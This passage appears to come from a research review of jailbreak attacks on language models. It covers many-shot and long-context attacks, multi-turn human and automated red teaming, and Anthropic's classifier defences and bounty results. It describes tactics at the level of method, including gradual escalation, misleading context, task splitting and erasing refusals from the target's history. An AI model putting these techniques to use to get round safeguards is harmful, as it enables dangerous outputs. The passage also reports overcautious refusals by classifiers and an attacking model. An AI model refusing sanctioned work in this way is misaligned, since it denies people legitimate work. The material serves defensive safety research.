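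*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, SafeEnd, that instead places one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's question. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the attack's success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example reduced it only to 58.0% at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. Position evidently mattered more than the number of refusals, since another defence that inserted ten safety examples still left the rate at 55.0%.

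GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attack better even without SafeEnd, which reduced the attack's success rate from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini. The defence had almost no effect on ordinary use of Llama 3.1. In one test, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The main table gives the 63.5% baseline for prompts with 32 examples, but a later passage gives it for 64, so the exact conditions are unclear. The attacks in the main test were also older than the defence, and an attacker who knew about the added example might find a way around it.

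### In-context learning as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues derived SafeEnd from a theory of why the attack works. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training example changes the model's weights slightly to make the example's answer more likely. They argue that an example in the prompt has a similar effect for the length of one reply, because the attention layers pass information from the example to later tokens in a way that is mathematically equivalent to a small, temporary change in the weights. If so, a prompt full of harmful answers would act like brief fine-tuning on those answers, and a refusal at the end would push the model back towards refusing.

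To look for this effect, they recorded the model's activations for the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. As examples were added, the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B moved from the region typical of harmful questions towards the region typical of harmless ones, and they had crossed over by 16 examples. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, prompts with 16 examples succeeded on only 16% of requests to the same Llama model and 7% of requests to the same Qwen model. The two studies used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that a model can refuse a harmful question even when its activations resemble those for harmless ones.

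The theory is an approximation that holds only when the total change is small. The published formula also averages the examples' effects instead of adding them, so it explains the direction of the shift better than its growth. Simple addition also doesn't explain how one refusal can cancel dozens of harmful answers. Chen and colleagues propose that a refusal has a much stronger effect than a harmful answer because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations. The Bayesian account also predicts a gradual shift, so the measured drift can't show which account is right.

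### Long prompts without harmful examples

If a many-shot attack works by teaching the model a harmful pattern, harmless examples shouldn't help the attacker. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 requests that the models refused when asked directly.

Kim and colleagues first filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of harmful examples, from 128 long ones to 2,048 short ones. Success depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, with one exchange repeated hundreds of times, or with meaningless filler text. On Llama models, these prompts often worked as well as the harmful ones or better. Examples on varied subjects had no consistent advantage over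 examples on one subject, which contradicts Anil and colleagues. Kim and colleagues suggest that their examples, taken from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than newly generated ones.

The main experiments began with an instruction to play a secret role, which is itself a jailbreak technique, so these results don't show that length alone defeats safety training. With a harmless instruction instead, the attacks mostly failed until the prompt approached its maximum length. Success first peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then declined, and rose again near the limit.

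Safety training may partly explain the surprising result with harmless examples. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. The instruction-tuned version was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Since Meta had trained the model against many-shot attacks, it may have learned to react to harmful examples in particular.

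Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, found a similar weakness without a role-play instruction. They put a harmful request at the start of the prompt and followed it with long, harmless text on a related subject. For 80 HarmBench requests, the table compares this method with the plain request and a many-shot attack.

| Model | Plain request | Many-shot | Harmless text |
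|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 12.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Harmless text was more effective than harmful examples on the three small open models, but much less effective on Gemini. On Mistral, the long text reduced refusals without increasing the number of harmful answers, apparently because the model also became worse at the task. Moving the request to the end of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate on both Llama and Qwen. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that software handling long documents place the user's request last.

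Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found that unrelated text had much less effect than related text. The two experiments put the request at opposite ends of the prompt, and only one added a role-play instruction, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

An attacker with a limited number of tokens can also do better by sending a few long prompts than by repeating a short one. With 50,000 tokens, an attacker could send a 100-token request 500 times or send about five prompts with 10,000 tokens of added text each. Shah and colleagues calculated from measured success rates for each request that the five long prompts were more likely to succeed. Their calculation leaves out the work of writing the added text, which an attacker can reuse.

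Longer prompts don't weaken refusals in every model. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers gave the agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper gives both about 40% and about 10% as the final rate.

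Grok 4 Fast refused less often in this test, but that didn't make it more dangerous. With 200,000 tokens of added text, it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, and its performance on harmful ones also fell sharply. A refusal rate measured on very long prompts can therefore be misleading unless the test also checks whether the model can still complete tasks.

### Models released in 2026

The long prompts that worked on 2023 models are now easy to detect. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) sent prompts with 256 examples to GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither the standard attack nor PANDAS succeeded on any of 80 requests. OpenAI's filters rejected the prompts before the model could answer, so the result shows that the complete service is protected but not how the model would respond without the filters. The method from *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* uses harmless text, which gives a filter no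 harmful examples to find, but it succeeded on only 2.5% of requests.

Attackers can also combine a few examples with other techniques. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations drawn from 67 techniques (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). One technique was to add invented earlier turns in which the assistant complies. They looked for combinations that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. Because these totals cover all the techniques together, they don't show how much the invented turns contributed.

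Some evidence suggests that examples still influence recent models. The security company Adversa AI hid harmful requests in short pattern-completion tasks and reports a success rate of 60% on GPT-5.4, compared with 0% on the older GPT-5. These figures come from the company's own web page, and the attack differs from the standard many-shot prompt. If the figures are correct, a filter that looks for hundreds of harmful examples would not be enough, because this attack needs only a few.

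## Multi-turn conversations led by human red teamers

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker writes only the user's messages, and the target model writes the replies. This gives the attacker less control over the text than a many-shot prompt, in which the attacker writes both sides of the dialogue, but it lets the attacker read each reply before deciding what to send next.

If *q*ₜ is the user's message at turn *t* and *r*ₜ is the reply of the model *M*, then:

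*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

The history *H*ₜ₋₁ contains every earlier message and reply, from *q*₁ and *r*₁ to *q*ₜ₋₁ and *r*ₜ₋₁. In a single-turn attack such as PAIR, the history is empty. When the model has already answered many questions about a subject willingly, another one looks like an ordinary continuation. A refusal also stays in the history, unless the attacker opens a new chat or goes back to an earlier message and continues from there.

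### How attackers use the history

In gradual escalation, each message builds on the chatbot's last reply and asks for slightly more. The bookshop's customer might ask about the mood of the novel, then why the last chapter is so much sadder, then which friendship the detective loses there.

An attacker can also build a misleading context by using earlier turns to establish something false that changes how the model interprets a later request. The customer says they have finished the novel and spends several messages preparing questions for a reading group. A request for notes on the confession scene then seems to come from someone who already knows the ending.

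The customer might split the task within one conversation by asking who was in the house on each of five nights, then comparing the lists with the dates of the crimes. Together the replies would identify the culprit, though no single reply would.

Gradual escalation usually ends in a reply that reveals the secret, so a filter that reads only that reply may still catch it. Task splitting produces no such reply, so the filter has to read the whole conversation. A misleading context may be impossible to detect from the text, because an honest customer could have written the same messages.

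### Professional testers against four defences

By 2024, several new defences had reported attack success rates near zero, mostly against automated single-turn attacks. Li and colleagues tested whether these defences would also stop human attackers using multi-turn conversations. They used experienced red teamers from Scale AI, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six red teamers attacked each defence.

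The testers used a chat window much like ChatGPT's. They could choose between three temperature settings, but they couldn't see token probabilities, edit the model's replies or write the first words of a reply.

The targets were four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to stay safe even when something disturbs its activations. DERTA trains it to refuse partway through a reply, much as the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues do. None of the four had a separate filter for prompts or replies.

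For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks (GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, PAIR, GPTFuzzer and ZeroShot) with their default settings. The human testers and the automated attacks used the same 240 HarmBench requests. A tester's jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged it successful. If the reviewer rejected it, another tester could make a new attempt, which a second reviewer checked. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the replies first and a person checked those it flagged. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the conversations that reviewers had approved, so the success rates for human testers are probably slightly too low.

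| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of the automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% (developers' tests) |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% (developers' tests) |

On the three open defences, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks. The 70-point gap for CYGNET is not a fair comparison, because the automated success rates of zero come from its developers' paper and may have been measured with a different system prompt. The automated results were also a poor guide to how the defences would compare against people, as RR and LAT differed by less than two points against the automated attacks but by 24 points against the testers.

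The study doesn't show how much of this gap is due to the conversation. About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn, but testers were never limited to a single message, so some of those requests might have succeeded with just one. Each request could receive up to three half-hour attempts by different people, which costs far more than running a program, but a determined criminal could spend much longer than half an hour on one question.

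The testers could also adapt to each defence. Each group worked through many requests against the same defence, and in a survey afterwards they described approaches that worked on one defence and failed on another. Their work was therefore an adaptive attack, whereas the automated attacks kept their default settings. Automated attacks tuned to each defence might have come closer to the testers' results.

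Optional survey comments from a small group of testers also give some evidence about how the conversation history affects an attack. Testers reported that LAT rarely complied once it had refused, and that one disrupted reply from RR spoiled the rest of the chat, so they had to restart or return to an earlier point. DERTA could often be persuaded to comply after refusing, and it had the highest attack success rate. This fits Wolf and colleagues' theoretical argument that a refusal in the history works against the attacker, and it suggests that the strength of this effect depends on the model's training. One tester said that all the defences were too cautious for ordinary use.

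In a second experiment, the testers attacked a version of Llama 3 that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge rather than teach refusal. They had 240 hours in total for 43 biosecurity questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks, but lower than their own rate against any of the four HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that the questions required more knowledge of biology than most testers had.

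The successful attacks from both experiments make up Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, an average of 5.4 per conversation. Each entry records the tester's main tactic, the time taken, the temperature setting and the tester's comments. The public version leaves out the model's replies and the most sensitive conversations.

### What students tried

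Professional testers bring habits from earlier jobs. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, recorded what less experienced people do. At Sapienza University of Rome, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to express bias, give harmful information or reveal a secret word in its instructions.

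The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The conversations averaged about three user messages. The researchers labelled each one with every technique it contained, so a conversation can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Type of technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made strings from earlier optimisation research | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
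| Escalation, false premises or example dialogues | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Role play, fiction or a harmless-looking purpose | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Distraction or overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting instructions | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claimed special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding or disguised wording | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

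Half of the conversations used role play, fiction or a harmless-looking purpose, but this was not clearly the most effective approach. Gradual escalation did better when students used it alone, succeeding in 12 of 36 conversations. The ready-made strings have the highest success rate in the table, although the margin of error is wide (12 successes out of 51).

The students' choice of task also affects these rates. Attempts to make the model break an arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, and Giarrusso and colleagues say this task skewed the overall results. A technique that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was. The table is therefore better evidence of which techniques people try first than of which work best.

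The researchers then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 of the successful conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 identified 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included the list of techniques. The test included no harmless conversations, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag ordinary users.

### Bounties for breaking a guarded model

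Companies can also add filters that check a conversation from outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

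Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten questions. Participants tried gradual escalation, role play, encodings and task splitting, and some used other language models to help. The researchers estimate from usage logs that the work took 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

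None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the automated grader could give points to very long replies that didn't explain much.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, built to block chemical weapons requests, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of machine-generated jailbreaks in testing, but people in the bounty programme never attacked it, so the strong result against humans applies only to the prototype.

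A public test soon produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same project, describes a week in February 2025 when anyone could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak and another used a borderline case. The four shared $55,000.

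This test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company that noticed someone repeatedly triggering its classifiers could investigate and update them.

The programmer Simon Willison criticised the first bounty for setting a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the goal by arguing that a non-expert needs reliable answers at every step of a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation is less reassuring if the attacker is an expert who needs only one missing step,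 or if the attacker can use a different jailbreak for each question.

### Screening the whole exchange

Classifiers that check the input and the reply separately can miss a connection between them. Suppose the customer asks whether the culprit is the first character the chatbot mentioned, and the chatbot answers "Yes". A classifier that reads only the reply would have no reason to block it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers were exploiting this weakness and replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

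The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on activations that the target model already produces. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

In bounty programmes, people tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. An attack counts as a "high-risk" finding if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

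| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Computation (old system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

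The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computation as running the model. The improvement in security is less certain because there were so few findings. At the earlier two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 high-risk findings, and would produce one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although participants learn from their failures. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions between programmes.

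The attacks that succeeded often made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult but harmless science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's capability.

Low refusal rates don't always carry over to more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced these blocks by about 85%, but the classifiers still block professional work in areas such as virology and drug development.

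### What human testing can and cannot establish

One person finding one verified jailbreak is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. Finding none is much weaker evidence that it works. For example, no participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

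According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that government bodies and outside organisations had tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks.

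Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The earlier tests were meant to find something broader, so the bypass doesn't contradict their results.

People can also disagree about whether an attack worked. Eduard Kovacs of the news site SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak that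 offers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating.

Human red teaming is a poor way to measure success rates. Participants choose which ideas to pursue and stop when they run out of time or win a prize, so the success rate depends partly on how they search. One high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that an attacker has a 1 in 198,000 chance of success. The person who found it needed 30 hours, and could presumably have reused the method afterwards.

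The range of attacks that red teamers find depends on who takes part and how much time they have. The professional testers all spoke English as their first language and mostly lacked scientific training, and the Italian students had two hours each. Both groups showed which tactics people choose when they are free to use any, and most of these use ordinary language. But prizes and automated graders can draw people towards methods that score well but would be of little use to a criminal.

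A finding is also hard to repeat on another model. The security company 0DIN runs its collection of known jailbreaks on new releases. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut the test short. Replaying old attacks can show that they have stopped working, but not whether a person could adapt them.

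Conversations are harder to replay than single prompts. In Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, the tester wrote each message after reading the previous reply. If a researcher sends the same messages to a new model, its replies will differ, and by the third or fourth turn a scripted message may refer to something the new model never said. A replay may therefore fail only because the script no longer fits the conversation, whereas a human tester would have changed the next message.

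## Automated attackers in conversation, and what equal conditions reveal

A program can also adapt each message to the last reply by using a second language model to write it. The tester gives this attacking model a goal and the conversation so far, and it drafts the next user message. The target replies with the whole history in its context window, and a judge, usually another model, scores the reply. The program then continues, rewords the message, returns to an earlier point or stops. PAIR works similarly but starts a new chat for every draft.

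To find the culprit in the detective novel, an attacking model might send the bookshop's chatbot a question about the house where the story takes place, then use a detail from the answer in a question about who had a key. If the chatbot refuses, the attacker can remove that exchange from the history and try something else. A human tester can do the same, but a program can repeat the procedure with hundreds of requests and many models.

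### From Crescendo to teams of attacking models

Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the goal, writing each message after the target has replied. GOAT, from October 2024, uses predefined attack strategies. X-Teaming, from April 2025, divides the work among several models, which plan a conversation, conduct it and improve the messages that fail.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares Crescendo and X-Teaming with three other attacks. Chain of Attack measures how close each reply comes in meaning to the forbidden answer. Foot-in-the-Door makes its request in small steps, on the theory that agreeing to one makes the next easier to accept. ActorBreaker approaches the subject through people or things connected with it.

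With the settings from their original papers, Chain of Attack worked on 92.5% of requests to GPT-4o, X-Teaming on 87.9%, Foot-in-the-Door on 86.8%, Crescendo on 74.2% and ActorBreaker on 64.8%. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack had the highest success rate, at 81.1%, and Crescendo had the lowest, at 24.1%. Most of the later methods scored much higher than Crescendo, but the attacks had different budgets and judges, so these figures don't show which method is better at conducting a conversation.

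### Five parts of an attack

To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt every attack from the same five parts.

| Part | What it does | How the five attacks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Decides whether a reply counts as a success, and may return a score that guides the next step | Two use a yes-or-no judge and three a five-point scale |
| Strategy | Sets the general approach, such as a persona or an order of topics | Three use a fixed strategy and two generate new ones |
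| Prompt generation | Writes the messages | Two write each message after the previous reply, and three plan the sequence in advance |
| Refinement | Rewords a message that failed | Most use the target's reply as a guide |
| Flow control | Decides whether to continue, retry, go back, restart or stop | Three react to refusals, one to similarity in meaning and one to the judge's score |

A researcher can then change one of the five parts and keep the other four the same, or run complete attacks with the same budget and judge. The tests used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench.

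In the generous setting, each attack kept the configuration from its original paper and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target per request. In the limited setting, each attack had at most ten exchanges, including retries, and couldn't restart. Zhang and colleagues scored the results first with each attack's own judge and then by requiring three judges to agree. The first table gives the attack success rates on GPT-5.

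| Attack on GPT-5 | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

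The second gives the same figures for GPT-4o, an older model.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
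| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

### The effect of the budget

The limit of ten exchanges reduced X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-5 from 56.6% to 31.8%. Chain of Attack's rate fell by 35 percentage points, and ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes. All three methods depend on many attempts. X-Teaming can start again with a new strategy, ActorBreaker can approach the subject through a different person or thing, and Chain of Attack can go back repeatedly when a conversation isn't working.

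Crescendo's rate barely changed on GPT-5 and rose by five points on GPT-4o. A smaller budget is unlikely to help an attack, and five points is eight requests out of 159, so the rise may be chance. Other differences of that size in the tables may be chance too.

### The effect of the judge

Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Its own judge only classifies replies as safe or unsafe, so it may count an unsafe reply that doesn't fulfil the request. Chain of Attack's judge is also lenient, yet it counted fewer than half as many Foot-in-the-Door successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to that attack's replies and inflate its results.

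Requiring all three judges to agree can also undercount successes. Suppose each judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, all three recognise a real success only 73% of the time (0.9³) and wrongly count a failure 0.1% of the time (0.1³). The stricter figures in the tables may therefore be somewhat too low. However, similar language models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so requiring agreement probably lowers both rates by less than this.

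A lenient judge can weaken an attack as well as inflate its score. If Foot-in-the-Door's judge accepts a vague answer, the program stops there, and a stricter judge later marks the conversation as a failure. Had the program used the stricter judge from the start, it might have continued and got a complete answer. The fall to 17.6% therefore includes both false successes and conversations that stopped before the attack had used all its chances.

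### How the rankings changed

With both conditions equal, Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last on GPT-5, and Crescendo rose from last place to second, behind X-Teaming. Crescendo also rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o and came first on the two Llama 3 models in the study. X-Teaming came second on those three models.

The order of the top two attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, is uncertain. Crescendo leads by 12 requests on GPT-4o and X-Teaming leads by 11 on GPT-5, and either gap could plausibly disappear in another run. On GPT-4o, both are much more clearly ahead of the other three attacks.

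Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of an attack at a time, keeping the budget and judges the same. Changes to prompt generation made the most difference, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Since the judges stayed the same, early stopping by a lenient judge can't explain all the differences between attacks. Crescendo and X-Teaming did best, possibly because they are the only two of the five attacks that write each message after the previous reply. That explanation fits the experience of human testers, although five attacks are too few to isolate one cause.

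One experiment compared repeated runs of a single general strategy with runs that each used a different prepared strategy. Each method had 15 runs, and each run attempted only the requests that had not yet succeeded. Both methods eventually found about the same number of failures. The prepared strategies produced slightly more varied opening messages, but most of that variety disappeared over the full conversations. The number of named strategies is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test is.

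The best attack also depends on the target. In a wider test of 21 models, scored by one judge on the five-point scale, Crescendo worked on 30.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while X-Teaming worked on only 3.1%. Testing that model with X-Teaming alone would have made it look almost immune. On GPT-5, X-Teaming did better than Crescendo, with a success rate of 32.7% against 25.2%. An attack that Zhang and colleagues developed from their results beat both methods on 19 of the 21 models. Its success rates ranged from 18.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.4% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model.

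### When the judge or the attacker fails

Automated tests usually assume that the judge scores replies correctly and that the attacking model keeps attacking. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) checked both assumptions in a pilot of 15 conversations of up to ten turns each. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges. The judges scored each reply from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). A conversation counted as a success if at least two judges gave a reply 4 or more.

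Four conversations succeeded, and all three judges gave each of them at least 4. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which didn't affect the result. For example, when GPT-5.2 declined to write a phishing email, two judges gave it 1, and the third gave it 2 for acknowledging the user's stated purpose. The judges also differed in how often they gave a 3, the score for general information that a user couldn't act on directly.

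This agreement is weak evidence of how well judges handle long conversations, because each judge saw only the current reply and would have missed a task split across turns. The attacks in *MT-JailBench* also use scores for individual replies, so the disagreement it measures mostly concerns what counts as an answer and doesn't show how well a judge can combine information from many turns.

Three of the four successes came on the first message, so they needed no conversation. The fourth came on the second turn, when the attacking model presented the phishing request as a security exercise. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by the later turns. This fits the theory that early refusals make later ones more likely, but there was only one conversation for each pairing of a model and a request, so Owiredu-Ashley treats the pattern as a reason for larger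 tests.

The attacking models caused more problems than the judges. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write them. In early trials of up to 30 turns, this model began to abandon its goal after about 15. It adopted the target's polite tone and thanked the target for its insights. It had been trained on single-turn attacks, while the conversation history contained more and more friendly, cooperative text.

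A limit of ten turns and an instruction to keep to the goal reduced the problem. The attacking model still refused to write three messages, all in conversations with Gemini. Gemini received no attack on those turns, so it looked slightly more resistant than it was. A test that reports only the target's success rate would not show these refusals.

Companies have begun to use much more capable attackers. In November 2026, Cisco began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos for the automated testing in its AI Defense product, as Narcisi (2026) reports in *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*. The product restricts tests to authorised targets and links each test to a named operator.

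### Attackers that learn from refusals

In most automated attacks, the attacking model and the target see the same conversation. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, tested an attack in which the attacking model retains more information than the target. When a message makes no progress, the program removes the exchange from the target's history, so the target then replies as if it had never refused. The attacking model keeps a short record of what it tried and why it failed.

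Each attack could make at most 20 queries per run, including retries, and the same judge scored every method. The table gives success rates for HarmBench requests using the larger of two attacking models. GOAT was the strongest of the older methods on both targets.

| Attack | GPT-4o, one run | GPT-4o, any of five runs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
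| Crescendo | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| GOAT | 10.0% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Attacker with memory of refusals | 24.4% | 42.2% | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On GPT-4o, the new attack did better in one run than GOAT did in five, so its advantage didn't come from having more attempts. With the smaller attacking model, it also matched or beat many of the older methods' results with the larger one.

Novikova and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The complete version succeeded on 51.1% of requests within five runs, averaged over one test on GPT-4o and one on Llama 3 8B. When refusals stayed in the target's history, the rate fell to 35.6%. When the program removed them but the attacking model kept no record of them, the rate was 36.1%. Giving the attacking model the judge's explanation of each failure, instead of a running summary, raised the rate to 48.3%.

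These figures suggest that an attacker gains little from erasing refusals unless it also learns from them. The evidence is limited, because the success rates on Llama move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies a test of only 15 requests. One more success on Llama would raise the average by 3.3 points, so the gap between 51.1% and 48.3% is negligible. The gap of about 15 points is more convincing.

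The judge's partial scores were also a poor guide to progress. A conversation whose score rose above 20 out of 100 was two to five times as likely to succeed later, but higher scores raised that likelihood little further. In one case the judge marked a reply as a success but scored it only 35. Rising scores may therefore show that the target has begun to engage with the subject, but not how close it is to giving a harmful answer.

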